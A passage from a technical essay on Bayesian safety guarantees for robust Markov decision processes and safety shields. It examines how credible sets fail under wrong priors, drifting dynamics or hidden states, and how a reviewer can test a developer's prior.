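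Permission should also be reversible. If the shield opens after 28 clean trials and the next use is unsafe, the uniform-prior limit jumps from 0.098 to 0.149. The shield then has to close, and reopening it takes 16 more clean trials.

### Intervals that can widen again

An interval that only ever narrows cannot recover from a misleading start. Suilen and colleagues designed their Bayesian intervals to widen when new data contradict them. Each transition has a current interval $[L,U]$ and a range of strengths $[\underline n,\overline n]$, which are the smallest and largest numbers of observations that the interval is supposed to be worth. If a batch of $N$ observations includes $k$ of this transition and agrees with the intervals, the new interval is

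$$\Big[\frac{\overline n\,L+k}{\overline n+N},\ \frac{\overline n\,U+k}{\overline n+N}\Big].$$

If an observed frequency falls below one of the lower bounds at that state-action pair, the update for the lower bounds uses $\underline n$ instead of $\overline n$. The same applies to the upper bounds when a frequency is above one of them. The old interval then has less weight, and the new one can extend beyond it. With the starting values from the experiments (strengths of 5 and 10), if an action has never led to an unsafe state, the upper bound on its probability of doing so reaches 0.1 after 45 trials.

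These intervals contain the posterior means that result from a range of priors, so they are not credible regions, even though the method is described as Bayesian. Their width shrinks roughly as $10/N$, faster than the sampling error, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. Suppose an action leads to two successors with equal probability, and the learner processes 1,000 observations in one batch. The interval is then about 0.01 wide, but the observed frequency has a standard error of 0.016, so the interval contains the true probability in only about 22% of datasets. According to the paper, the learner will correct itself later, but a shield that relied on the interval at that moment would fall far short of a 95% guarantee.

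The paper also gives intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, which are supposed to contain the whole true model with a stated probability. Covering all transitions at once requires dividing the allowed error rate among them. The printed formula instead divides the width of each interval by the number of transitions, which makes the intervals narrower as the model grows. If the software does the same, these intervals are too narrow as well.

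In the experiments, the Bayesian intervals led to an optimal policy sooner than the alternatives in every test environment. One environment was a chain of 30 states in which each step forward risks a return to the start. Unlucky early data made the learner choose wrong actions after about five runs through the chain, and it needed about 100 runs to recover. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, UCRL2, made a similar error after about 1,000 runs and needed 100,000 to recover. The robust policies usually performed at least as well as predicted. Planning with point estimates was especially prone to overestimating performance.

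Suilen and colleagues also swapped the transition probabilities partway through learning. They capped the strengths so that old data never counted for more than a set number of observations, and with this cap only their method found the best policy both before and after the change. A lower cap made it adapt faster. This is useful for machines that wear out, but a capped interval can never become as precise as one based on the full record.

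### A credible set that only shrinks

*Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* uses credible sets of threat prototypes and has no rule for restoring a prototype once it is removed. If one prototype's posterior probability reaches a locking threshold, the planner reduces the set for that location to that prototype alone. Otherwise, it removes every prototype whose probability is below a pruning threshold.

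If the set drops the true prototype, the error is permanent. The posterior still covers the full list of prototypes, so later observations may raise the true one's probability almost to one. But the planner considers only the prototypes left in the set, so it will keep planning against a wrong one. The paper acknowledges that this can bias the final policy. Its guarantee that the true expected return is at least the robust one holds with the probability that every location's set still contains the true prototype, and a designer has to work out that probability.

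With a locking threshold of 0.95, each location can lock onto a wrong prototype with posterior probability up to 5%. With 12 independent locations, as in the first experiment, the chance of at least one such error could reach 46%. The betting argument gives a limit that also holds whichever prototype is true and however many updates are made. If a location has three prototypes that start equally likely, the probability that the true one ever falls to $\varepsilon$ or below is at most $3\varepsilon$. To keep the total error over 12 locations under 5%, the designer can prune only below about 0.0014 and lock only above 0.9986. With thresholds this strict, a set that never widens is defensible, as long as the true threat is on the list and doesn't change.

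Over 2,000 simulated steps, the adaptive planner, which used the shrinking set, exposed the aircraft to detection 39 times on average, compared with 241 for a planner that used only the most probable prototype and 90 for a robust planner that did not learn. Learning reduced exposure because, for each threat, there was a sensing action safer than the cautious default. When the threats followed less regular distributions, the figures over 3,000 steps were closer together, at 77, 109 and 88 respectively.

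These tests do not examine the main risk, since every simulated threat came from the list. The movement probabilities were also the same for all prototypes, so the experiments involved no uncertainty about transitions. The planner penalizes exposure but can accept more of it in exchange for information, so it sets no limit on the probability of being detected.

### Verifying a requirement directly from the posterior

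A shield based on an interval MDP can block actions that are safe in every realistic model, because an interval MDP is rectangular. Suppose a route across the floor of unknown friction requires two manoeuvres whose risks both depend on the friction. The first has risk $x$ and the second $0.1-x$, with $x$ unknown between 0 and 0.1. The chance of an accident on the route is at most 0.1. The interval MDP allows both risks to be 0.1 at once, which gives a 0.19 chance of an accident, so the shield blocks the route.

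An analyst with a parametric model can avoid this by expressing the probability of reaching an unsafe state as a function of the parameters, finding the region of parameter values that keeps it within the limit, and computing that region's posterior probability. The route's risk is within the limit for every $x$, so it meets the requirement with posterior probability 1. If the requirement is instead a total risk of at most 0.1 over ten uses of one action, the region is $\theta\le1-0.9^{1/10}\approx0.0105$. With a uniform prior, its posterior probability is 42% after 50 clean trials and reaches 95% after 284.

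The result is the probability that the requirement is met, with no loss from rectangular sets or concentration inequalities. But it applies to a given policy, and the safe region can be hard to find when there are many parameters. For larger models, the analyst can estimate this probability from the share of posterior samples that meet the requirement.

In continuous physical systems, a safety filter can serve as the shield by adjusting the control input before the system leaves a safe region. Leung and Paré (2025), in *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*, consider systems whose structure is known but whose stored energy must be learned from data. They build one credible set for the energy, which determines the safe region, and another for the system's motion, which determines how strongly the filter must act. If each set has 97.5% credibility,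 the union bound gives a probability of at least 95% that a system starting inside the region never leaves it. This guarantee depends only on whether the two sets contain the true energy and motion, so the risk doesn't accumulate with each step, as it can when a shield limits the risk of each action separately. In simulations of a mass and spring, the filter kept the system safe despite few and noisy observations.

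Leung and Paré state their credible level for each energy function separately, but the proof requires all the functions to lie within their bands at the same time. These conditions are the same for a mass and spring, which has only one uncertain energy term that matters here. For a machine with several uncertain energy terms, the designer would have to divide the allowed probability of error among them.

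## What a credible level means when the prior is wrong

Every credible level used so far, including the 95% for Leung and Paré's safety filter, is correct only given the prior. A wrong prior may lower the real coverage by a percentage point or two, or it may cause a 95% limit to fail for practically every dataset. The loss depends on how the prior compares with the true system and how much data there is to correct it.

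### Correct on average over the prior

Let $C(D)$ be a region that has posterior probability at least $1-\delta$ for every dataset $D$. Suppose nature draws the true model $P^\star$ from the prior $\pi$, and $P^\star$ then generates $D$. Averaging the posterior probability over datasets gives

$$\mathbb P\big[P^\star\in C(D)\big]=\mathbb E_D\Big[\mathbb P\big(P^\star\in C(D)\mid D\big)\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

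The average can also run in the other order, first over the datasets that one model generates and then over models. Write $\kappa(P)$ for the coverage under model $P$, the share of its datasets for which the region contains it. Then

$$\int \kappa(P)\,\pi(P)\,dP\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

When the true model is drawn from the prior, a 95% credible region contains it at least 95% of the time. For any single model, the coverage can be anything from 0 to 100%. For example, with a uniform prior and 50 trials, the 95% upper limit on the risk $\theta$ ranges from 0.057 if no trials are unsafe to 0.999 if all of them are. The limit therefore always covers a true risk below 0.057 and never covers one above 0.999.

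The table shows the coverage of the 95% upper limit after 50 trials under three priors. A uniform Dirichlet prior over 20 successors gives the probability of a single unsafe successor a Beta(1, 19) prior. The Beta(1, 999) prior has the same weight as about 1,000 safe trials.

| Prior for $\theta$ | True risk 0.01 | True risk 0.05 | True risk 0.2 | Average over the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 100% | 100% | 95.2% | 95% |
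| Beta(1, 19) | 100% | 92.3% | 69.3% | 95% |
| Beta(1, 999) | below 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

Under the Beta(1, 19) prior, the limit after 50 trials is 0.0425 with no unsafe outcomes and 0.067 with one. If the true risk is 0.05, the limit is therefore too low only when there are no unsafe outcomes, which happens with probability $0.95^{50}\approx7.7\%$. The limit is above the true risk in the other 92.3% of cases.

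That shortfall is small, but it occurs at a risk of 0.05, which is the prior's mean and so not a difficult case for it. The prior gives 56% probability to risks below 0.0425, where the limit cannot fail. All of the failures therefore come from the other 44% of models, where the limit fails 11.4% of the time on average. The failures of any upper limit on risk are concentrated to some degree on the more dangerous systems, because the limit can only be too low when the risk is high.

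### Where the prior came from

Whether the average over the prior matters depends on where the prior comes from. In the best case, the prior describes a real population. If a manufacturer has measured the risks of several hundred earlier designs, and the new design is typical of them, then a 95% credible limit is correct for 95% of such designs.

Doob proved that, as data accumulate, the posterior converges to the true parameter value, except possibly for values in a set to which the prior gives probability zero. Freedman (1963), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, calls this theorem "completely satisfactory" for the case where the parameter really is drawn from the prior. In that case, the parameter is almost surely not one of the exceptions.

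More often the prior is a person's considered belief. Sosa and colleagues give the example of the probability that a particular horse wins a race, which makes little sense as a frequency. They also set out five axioms of rational preference, which imply that degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability and be updated by Bayes' theorem. The axioms make a person's beliefs consistent but not necessarily accurate, and an engineer who starts from Beta(1, 999) satisfies all five. The 95% then describes what this engineer should believe, and a regulator has reason to adopt it only if she shares the prior or trusts the engineer's judgement.

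In much of the work on robust MDPs, the prior is a uniform Dirichlet, chosen because it makes the posterior easy to compute. It need not reflect anyone's beliefs, and no population of systems follows it. Freedman thinks that with such priors it becomes important to know for which parameter values the method fails. Until someone has worked that out, the 95% credible level depends on a prior chosen by convention, and an operator shouldn't report it as a success rate.

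### A limit on the damage

If the true systems do come from a population, but not the one that the prior describes, there is a simple limit on the harm. Let $g$ be the density of models in the real population, and suppose that $g(P)\le c\,\pi(P)$ for every model. The average failure rate is then

$$\int\big(1-\kappa(P)\big)\,g(P)\,dP\ \le\ c\int\big(1-\kappa(P)\big)\,\pi(P)\,dP\ \le\ c\,\delta .$$

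For example, suppose that designs with a risk below 0.0425 never need approval, so a regulator sees only the rest, and that these otherwise follow the Beta(1, 19) prior. Their density is then 1/0.438, or 2.28, times the prior's, so their average failure rate is at most $2.28\times5\%=11.4\%$. The rate found above equals this bound, so no factor smaller than $c$ works in general.

The factor $c$ is largest where the population has many systems and the prior expects few. With a Beta(1, 999) prior and a real population spread evenly over risks from 0 to 0.01, $c$ is about 2,300, because the prior's density is tiny near 0.01. At $\delta=0.05$, the limit is useless once $c$ reaches 20. The limit is also useless for one fixed system, because a population concentrated on a single point has no finite $c$.

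In a model with many state-action pairs, the comparison should be made pair by pair. If the densities differ by a factor of 1.1 in each of 400 independent pairs, the factor for whole models could be $1.1^{400}$, which is more than $10^{16}$. But if the planner divides $\delta$ among the pairs and fixes the number of trials of each in advance, each pair's failure rate is at most 1.1 times its share of $\delta$, and these rates add up to at most $1.1\,\delta$.

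### How long the data take to correct a confident prior

The Beta(1, 999) prior gives an upper limit of 0.003 after 50 clean trials. If the true risk is 0.05, this limit is too low by a factor of about 17, and no plausible record of 50 trials would have made it high enough. More trials will eventually fix this, and we can estimate how many are needed with a normal approximation.

After $n$ trials, a typical record contains $0.05n$ unsafe outcomes, so the posterior is Beta($1+0.05n$, $999+0.95n$). Write $N=n+1000$ for the sum of its parameters. The posterior mean is

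$$\frac{1+0.05n}{N}=0.05-\frac{49}{N},$$

and the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{0.05\times0.95/N}=0.218/\sqrt N$. The 95% limit is the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, so it reaches 0.05 when

$$1.645\times\frac{0.218}{\sqrt N}=\frac{49}{N},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sqrt N\approx137 .$$

This gives $N\approx18{,}700$, so the limit needs about 18,000 trials, during which the action will have had some 900 unsafe outcomes.

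Even then, the limit is high enough in only about half of all datasets, because half contain fewer unsafe outcomes than the typical dataset. By the same approximation, coverage is about $\Phi(1.645-225/\sqrt N)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, and it reaches 90% at roughly 380,000 trials. Engineers would notice the problem long before this, but not from the posterior limit alone.

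### When the prior stops mattering

The reason for expecting the data to win in the end is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Take one state-action pair with finitely many successors, all of which have positive probability. Let $\hat p$ be the observed frequencies after $n$ visits. If the prior density is continuous and positive around the true vector $p^\star$, the posterior satisfies

$$\sqrt n\,(p-\hat p)\ \big|\ D\ \ \longrightarrow\ \ \mathcal N\big(0,\ \mathrm{diag}(p^\star)-p^\star p^{\star\top}\big).$$

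The sampling error $\sqrt n\,(\hat p-p^\star)$ has the same limiting distribution as the posterior of $\sqrt n\,(p-\hat p)$, so credible and confidence regions of the same shape have the same coverage in the limit. The prior stops mattering because the likelihood concentrates on a window whose width shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, and once the prior density is nearly constant across that window, it cancels from Bayes' rule. This can take a lot of data. Near a risk of 0.05, the Beta(1, 999) density falls by a factor of $e$ for every 0.00095 of extra risk, so the standard error has to be well below 0.00095 before the prior cancels. Reducing it to 0.00095 already takes about 50,000 trials.

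The large-sample results in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* assume that the number of visits to every state and action grows without limit and that the prior becomes negligible. These assumptions are reasonable for comparing the sizes of sets, but they exclude the problem of a wrong prior, and at least one of them is often false in a safety application.

One difficulty is getting enough visits to the actions that matter most. A careful policy avoids actions that look dangerous, and a shield blocks them, so most of the data come from other actions.

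When the probability of an unsafe outcome is near zero, the prior can matter even after many trials. With a risk of 1 in 10,000, a record of 50,000 trials contains about five unsafe outcomes, which is too few for the posterior to look normal. As long as the record is clean, the prior's relative influence may never fade. For example, lowering the unsafe outcome's Dirichlet parameter from 1 to 0.05, as in the sparse prior over 20 successors, lowers the 95% limit after $n$ clean trials from about $3/n$ to about $0.27/n$. Both limits go to zero, but the first is about eleven times the second whether $n$ is 50 or 50 million. An analyst who has to show that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 would need about 3,000 clean trials with a parameter of 1 and about 270 with a parameter of 0.05.

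The third problem is the number of successors. Boucheron and Gassiat (2009), in *A Bernstein-Von Mises Theorem for discrete probability distributions*, prove a version of the theorem in which the number of possible outcomes grows with the data. Their condition is roughly that $k^3\le n\,p_{\min}$, where $k$ is the number of outcomes and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest outcome probability. With five equally likely successors, this requires 625 visits to one state-action pair, and with 20 it requires 160,000. The condition is sufficient but perhaps not necessary, so these numbers only indicate the scale. The theorem is also much harder to apply to the whole probability vector than to a single merged probability, such as that of reaching any unsafe state.

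Finally, no amount of data can give probability to parameter values that the prior rules out. Freedman proved that, when observations can take finitely many values, the posterior converges to the true parameter value if and only if that value is in the prior's support, the smallest closed set with prior probability 1. It is therefore advisable to give positive prior probability to every neighbourhood of every possible value, which *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) calls Cromwell's rule.

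Suppose one analyst is certain that an action's risk is zero, while another is 99.9% certain and spreads the remaining 0.1% evenly over all risks from 0 to 1. After 50 safe trials, both report a 95% limit of zero. If the next trial is unsafe, the second analyst's limit jumps to 0.088. The first analyst cannot apply Bayes' rule, because the observation had probability zero under every model the prior allowed. Software that only adds counts to Dirichlet parameters might not detect this, and would return a posterior that no prior of this kind could have produced.

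For a finite MDP whose prior respects Cromwell's rule, the posterior behaves well in the long run. *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) considers a $k$-sided die and a group of Bayesians who all give at least some fixed amount of prior probability to every reasonable region. Their posteriors all concentrate near the observed proportions, with explicit bounds, for every possible sequence of throws. The result applies to each state-action pair in a finite MDP, with the possible next states as the sides of the die, provided that the agent keeps sampling that pair.

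### Infinitely many outcomes

These results require finitely many outcomes, which excludes a queue that can grow to any length or a position on a continuous scale. With infinitely many outcomes, the posterior can converge to the wrong distribution even when the prior obeys Cromwell's rule. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) describes an earlier example of Freedman's in which the data come from a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4. The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, yet the posterior converges to a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. Freedman's explanation is that any finite dataset leaves infinitely many outcomes unseen, so conclusions about them depend on the prior's assumptions about the tail.

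He also showed that such failures are typical in a topological sense. The pairs of prior and true distribution for which the posterior converges to the truth form a negligible subset of all pairs.

Diaconis and Freedman report the Bayesian reaction as "Oh, nobody would ever use a prior like that." This is a fair reply to an example constructed to fail, so they looked for failures among priors that people do use. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, had already found that adding a lump of probability on a single distribution to a well-behaved prior can make its estimates inconsistent. Such a mixture resembles priors that Jeffreys proposed for testing hypotheses.

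In their 1986 example, they estimate a fixed quantity from noisy measurements without knowing the shape of the noise distribution. They put a normal prior on the quantity and a symmetric version of a Dirichlet prior, centred on a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, on the noise. For some noise distributions with three humps, the estimate does not converge to the true value. With a large sample, it is about equally likely to be near one wrong value above the truth or another the same distance below it. The mean or median of the measurements would have converged to the true value.

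Still, this warning applies only to particular priors. The posterior does converge to the truth under Dirichlet priors on a countable set of outcomes, and under the wider class of tail-free priors, which assign probability to one outcome after another in independent random shares. Diaconis and Freedman also find that the posterior converges in their measurement example if the noise density has a single peak and falls away on both sides. An analyst with an infinite state space therefore has to know which theorem covers the prior in use.

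In control problems, the data are also not independent, because each input depends on earlier states. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees*, give conditions under which the posterior still converges when there are countably many candidate parameter values. Their controller plans against a credible interval that shrinks as data accumulate, and they prove stability in the limit as the posterior converges to the true parameter. These long-run results give no coverage rate for the early steps, when the interval depends mostly on the prior.

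### Brittleness

Owhadi and colleagues study how far a posterior conclusion can move if the analyst changes the prior and model very slightly. They measure the change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. They prove that if continuous measurements are recorded with enough precision, the conclusion can move across its whole possible range, however small the change and however many measurements there are.

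In their example, an analyst estimates the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 from a single reading very close to 0.5. The original model is a family of densities with a parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1, where a higher $\theta$ means a higher mean. With a uniform prior on $\theta$, the posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5. They then cut an extremely narrow gap around 0.5 into every density with $\theta$ below 0.999. This barely changes the densities, but nearly all of them now give the reading almost no probability. The posterior therefore moves to $\theta\ge0.999$, and the estimated mean jumps to nearly 1.

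One objection is that whoever placed the gap already knew the reading. Owhadi and colleagues reply that any Bayesian sensitivity analysis looks for the worst prior given the data, so this objection would rule out all such analyses. That reply seems to dismiss the objection too quickly, because an analyst who fixes the prior in advance is in no danger from a gap that someone places afterwards. Owhadi and colleagues do accept that the worst case given the data is not the only measure of robustness, and they suggest also measuring how often two priors would lead to different conclusions over random datasets.

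Another objection is that the altered models are unrealistic because they make the observed data so improbable. Their answer to this objection is stronger. They take a quantity whose prior estimate can be at most 0.5 and require every model to give the data a probability within a factor $\alpha$ of a reference value. The highest possible posterior estimate is then $1/(1+\alpha^{-2})$. If $\alpha=1$, it stays at 0.5, but the data have the same probability under every model, so nobody can learn anything from them. The highest estimate is already 0.8 at $\alpha=2$ and 0.99 at $\alpha=10$. If the tolerance applies to each measurement separately, more data make the problem worse. With a tolerance of 10% and 50 measurements, the highest estimate exceeds 0.999.

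None of this applies directly to a small finite MDP. The longer paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), notes that posterior conclusions are robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes. In the clean-trials example, the probability of 50 clean trials is $(1-\theta)^{50}$, so the risk determines the probability of the data. Changing a small $\theta$ by 0.001 changes that probability by only about 5%, so a tiny adjustment cannot make a dangerous action likely to produce the record. With precise continuous readings, the quantity of interest has almost no connection to the probability of the exact data.

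Some of the problem returns with a fine grid, and Owhadi and colleagues include discretised continuous systems in their warning. If an action spreads its probability evenly over 200 cells, moving 0.005 of probability is enough to give an observed cell zero probability. They suggest that coarser models may be more robust. In an MDP, however, two positions that share a coarse cell may have different futures, and no prior can correct the resulting error in the model.

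### A wrong model

A wrong prior gives the true system too little weight, but data can increase that weight as long as the true system is among the candidate models. If the model is wrong, so that no candidate is the true system, the posterior converges under regularity conditions to the candidate with the smallest relative entropy from the truth, as Owhadi and colleagues explain. The credible region keeps shrinking around this candidate, so more data makes the analyst more confident without reducing the error.

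Drifting dynamics are a common case. Suppose a machine's risk rises steadily from 0 to 0.04 over 500 trials as it wears, and 10 of the trials are unsafe. The 95% limit with a uniform prior is about 0.034, although the risk is now 0.04. If the same wear happens over 5,000 trials with 100 unsafe outcomes, the limit is 0.024, which is even further below the current risk despite ten times as much data. The exact binomial limit is almost the same in both cases, because it also assumes a constant risk.

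A hidden state has a similar effect. Suppose a robot slips on 0.1% of its steps on dry days and 10% on wet days, half the days are wet, and the model doesn't include the weather. The estimated slip probability will be about 5% per step, which is correct on average. But after a slip, the day is wet with probability 99%, so the next step has a slip probability of 9.9%. A planner who uses the model to decide whether the robot should try again will underestimate the danger by about half, and both kinds of set will narrow around the 5% estimate as data accumulate.

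The assumed shape of a distribution can also be wrong. Owhadi and colleagues fit a normal distribution to data that aren't normal and estimate the probability of a value at least six standard deviations from the mean. Under another distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, that probability can be up to about 14 million times larger. They call the comparison almost perversely extreme, since data from such a distribution would look nothing like a normal sample. A milder error is quite possible, in which most of the data look normal but the fitted tail is too thin. For the shop with normally distributed demand, this error would hardly affect the estimated average profit but could badly understate the chance of running out.

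A prior that wrongly treats states as independent can understate the risk of several flaws occurring together. Suppose engineers give each of ten actions a 1% probability of a serious flaw, and the system can cope with up to two flawed actions. If the flaws are independent, the probability of three or more is about 0.011%. If they all have one common cause, it is 1%, roughly 90 times higher. When the flaws are fixed but unknown, assuming independence is an error in the joint prior, and enough trials of every action would correct it. If a shared condition such as the weather changes all the risks from day to day, that condition is a hidden state, and more trials won't correct the error.

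The union bound holds under any form of dependence, but a percentile over complete models drawn from the posterior can be wrong if the posterior misrepresents that dependence. For example, the figure of 0.30 expected unsafe outcomes for the ten-action route was calculated assuming independent risks.

| Error | Does more data of the same kind correct it? | Does it also break an exact frequentist set? |
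|---|---|---|
| Prior weight in the wrong place | Yes, but perhaps very slowly | No |
| A possible transition ruled out in advance | No | Yes, if the set uses the same list |
| Drifting dynamics | No | Yes |
| Hidden state | No | Yes |
| Wrong shape of distribution | No | Yes, if the set uses the same shape |
| False independence between fixed, unknown risks | Yes, given trials of every pair | No, with a union bound |

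Switching to frequentist sets therefore removes the first and last errors but not the others. In a system that has run for years and has plenty of data on every action, drift and hidden states are probably the larger worry.

### Whether prior knowledge counts as evidence

Bayesians can fairly object that ignoring what people already know is also a mistake. Suppose a manufacturer has run about 1,000 trials of the same action on an identical machine, all of them safe. Starting from a uniform prior, those trials give Beta(1, 999), so the prior that failed badly at a true risk of 0.05 now summarizes real data. An analyst who insisted on a uniform prior would report a limit of 0.057 after 50 new clean trials, and might ask for hundreds more, with added expense and danger, to learn what the records already contain.

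Frequentists would also use the earlier trials. They would add them to the new ones and compute the exact limit for 1,050 clean trials, $1-0.05^{1/1050}\approx0.00285$, which matches the Bayesian limit to this precision. The disagreement is about a prior of the same strength that rests on an engineer's confidence instead of trials. It produces the same posterior and the same limit, but an engineer's confidence is much harder to examine than earlier trials, since anyone can ask when the trials took place and whether the floor was wet.

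The Bayesian case is stronger for knowledge that doesn't come as counts. An engineer who has inspected a weld may have good reason to think its risk is probably below 0.01. A frequentist must either rule out higher risks or ignore her judgment. Ruling them out is more dangerous, because if she is wrong, data can no longer correct the error, as they could under a prior that gives high risks a low probability.

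Diaconis and Freedman also give a Bayesian reason to care about frequentist performance. They show that convergence to the truth is equivalent, in subjective terms, to eventual agreement among people who start from different priors. This is close to what a developer and a regulator need. If the regulator starts from the uniform prior and the developer from Beta(1, 999), their limits after 50 clean trials are 0.057 and 0.003, so they have to resolve their disagreement about the prior itself. After 10,000 clean trials, the limits are 0.00030 and 0.00027, and the choice of prior makes little difference.

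## Checking and protecting a guarantee against a wrong prior

A developer and a regulator who start from different priors can settle their disagreement without running 10,000 trials. The regulator can check how much of the developer's claim comes from the prior, and the developer can report a limit that depends less on the prior.

### Counting the imaginary trials

A reviewer can start by converting the prior for each state and action into a number of trials. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, shows how much weight the prior keeps. If the parameters of a Dirichlet prior sum to $s$ and the prior mean of an outcome is $\mu$, then after $k$ occurrences in $n$ trials the posterior mean is

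$$\frac{s\mu+k}{s+n}.$$

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed frequency, with weights $s$ and $n$. For the developer's Beta(1, 999) prior, $s$ is 1,000, so after 50 trials the prior still has 95% of the weight. If the prior is not a Beta distribution, the reviewer can find the Beta distribution with the same mean $\mu$ and variance $V$, which has $s=\mu(1-\mu)/V-1$. For example, a parametric model that implies a risk of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01 has the same weight as about 195 trials.

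The conversion also works in the other direction. In *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference*, Evans, Guttman and Li (2017) ask an expert for the most likely value and for bounds that hold with "virtual certainty", such as 99%, then solve for the prior's parameters. An engineer who is 99% sure that the risk is below 0.01, and who thinks zero is the most likely value, gets a Beta(1, 458) prior, which is equivalent to a uniform prior plus 457 trials without a failure. Someone might readily agree to the 99% bound but hesitate to claim evidence worth 457 such trials.

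A low count doesn't prove that a prior is harmless. The sparse prior over 20 successors is worth only one trial, yet it lowers the limit after 50 clean trials to 0.005. (Evans and colleagues avoid such priors by requiring every parameter to be at least 1.)

### Looking for conflict between prior and data

The next check is whether the data would have been surprising under the prior. Let $m(k)$ be the probability under the prior of seeing $k$ unsafe outcomes. The reviewer adds up $m(k)$ over every $k$ that is no more probable than the observed count. A small total means that the observed count lies where the prior put almost no probability. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) traces this kind of check to Box, who used it to criticise the model and the prior together. Evans and Moshonov later argued that a check of the prior alone should use only a sufficient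 statistic, which here is the number of unsafe outcomes.

Under a Beta(1, 999) prior, the probability of at least one unsafe outcome in 50 trials is 0.048, and the probability of at least two is 0.002. If the true risk is 0.05, two or more unsafe outcomes occur in 72% of such datasets, so the reviewer would usually notice the conflict between the prior and the data.

But for a clean record the total is 1, because a clean record is the most likely outcome under this prior. If the true risk is 0.01, 61% of datasets of 50 trials are clean, and in all of them the developer's limit of 0.003 is too low, yet the check shows no conflict. The check is therefore weakest on clean records, where an optimistic prior does most harm. *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) recalls a proof that, as data accumulate, the check detects a true value in a region of low prior probability. At a risk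 of 0.01, a typical record of 500 trials has five unsafe outcomes, which gives a total of 0.004.

The check is much stronger when many state-action pairs share the same prior. If 400 pairs have 50 trials each, a Beta(1, 999) prior predicts that about 19 of them will have at least one unsafe outcome. If the risk is actually 0.01 in every pair, about 158 will have at least one.

This check also can't detect drift, because the number of unsafe outcomes doesn't depend on their order. Evans and colleagues advise testing separately whether the trials are independent draws from one distribution, for example with a runs test. For the machine that wears out over 5,000 trials, a typical record has 25 unsafe outcomes in the first half and 75 in the second. If the risk were constant, 75 or more of the 100 would fall in the second half in fewer than one in a million such records.

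*Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) points out that a conflict between the prior and the data may not require any change, since the data sometimes outweigh the prior. Otherwise, the analyst can move through a series of weaker priors, prepared before seeing the data, until the conflict disappears. For a safety claim, preparing the series in advance seems essential, because a developer who can choose the replacement prior after seeing the data can pick the one that gives the lowest limit.

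### Recomputing the guarantee under other priors

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) distinguishes two reasons to consider many priors. A robust analysis computes the highest and lowest answers, and a small gap means the choice of prior hardly matters. A conservative analysis, which is what a regulator mostly needs, only checks whether the worst answer is still acceptable.

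For 50 clean trials, the limit is 0.057 under the uniform prior, 0.0425 under Beta(1, 19), and 0.0375 under Beta(½, ½), another common default. All three limits meet a requirement of 0.06, but only the limit under Beta(½, ½) meets a requirement of 0.04. In a full MDP, the reviewer should keep the developer's policy and recompute only its guarantee, because planning again under each prior would produce guarantees for policies that won't be used.

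The reviewer can use a density ratio class instead of a few named priors. This class contains every prior whose density, up to scaling, lies between two given functions. If the upper function is $c$ times the lower one, the posterior odds that a limit fails can rise by at most a factor of $c$. Starting from the uniform prior, $c=10$ raises the limit for 50 clean trials from 0.057 to 0.098.

The result depends on which prior the class is centred on. If the reviewer starts from Beta(1, 999) instead, the same factor of 10 raises the limit only from 0.003 to 0.005. The claim would then look stable even though every prior in the class is far too confident. At least one of the priors should therefore come from someone who doesn't share the developer's opinion.

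### Simulating coverage at fixed models

The last check tests the whole method on a model chosen to be difficult for it:

1. Fix the true transition probabilities, for instance with a risk just above the claimed limit.
2. Generate 1,000 datasets by the same rules that the developer followed, including the rule for when to stop.
3. Run the entire method on each dataset, from the prior to the claimed return or risk.
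4. Count how often the claim is false.

The developer's limit fails in about 86% of datasets when the risk is just above 0.003, while the uniform-prior limit fails in 5.3% when the risk is just above 0.057. Testing each method on risks drawn from its own prior would hide this difference. With 1,000 datasets, the standard error of a 5% failure rate is 0.7 percentage points.

A simulation covers only the models that the reviewer thought of, and an MDP with 400 uncertain state-action pairs has too many possible models to search, so it makes sense to raise the risk at the pairs the policy visits most. Even then, a rectangular worst case can hide the effect of a bad prior until someone tightens the ambiguity sets. The simulated trials are also independent with constant risk unless the reviewer changes those assumptions. Adding wear or changes in weather takes little extra work and tests the model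 as well as the prior.

### Taking the worst prior mean

Walley's *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996) considers drawing coloured marbles from a bag whose contents are completely unknown. The person drawing may not even know which colours are possible, so Walley argues that the conclusions shouldn't depend on how the analyst lists the outcomes. With a uniform Dirichlet prior they do, which is why a finer grid of safe states lowered the limit on an unsafe one.

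Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model considers Dirichlet priors with every possible mean and a fixed total strength $s$, and takes the worst result. For an outcome that occurred $k$ times in $n$ trials, Bernard shows that the most pessimistic posterior is Beta($k+s$, $n-k$), which is equivalent to adding $s$ imaginary occurrences of that outcome. If $s=2$ and the outcome never occurred in 50 trials, the posterior is Beta(2, 50), and the 95% upper limit on the outcome's probability is 0.090. This limit is the same whether the analyst divides the safe outcomes into one cell or 200.

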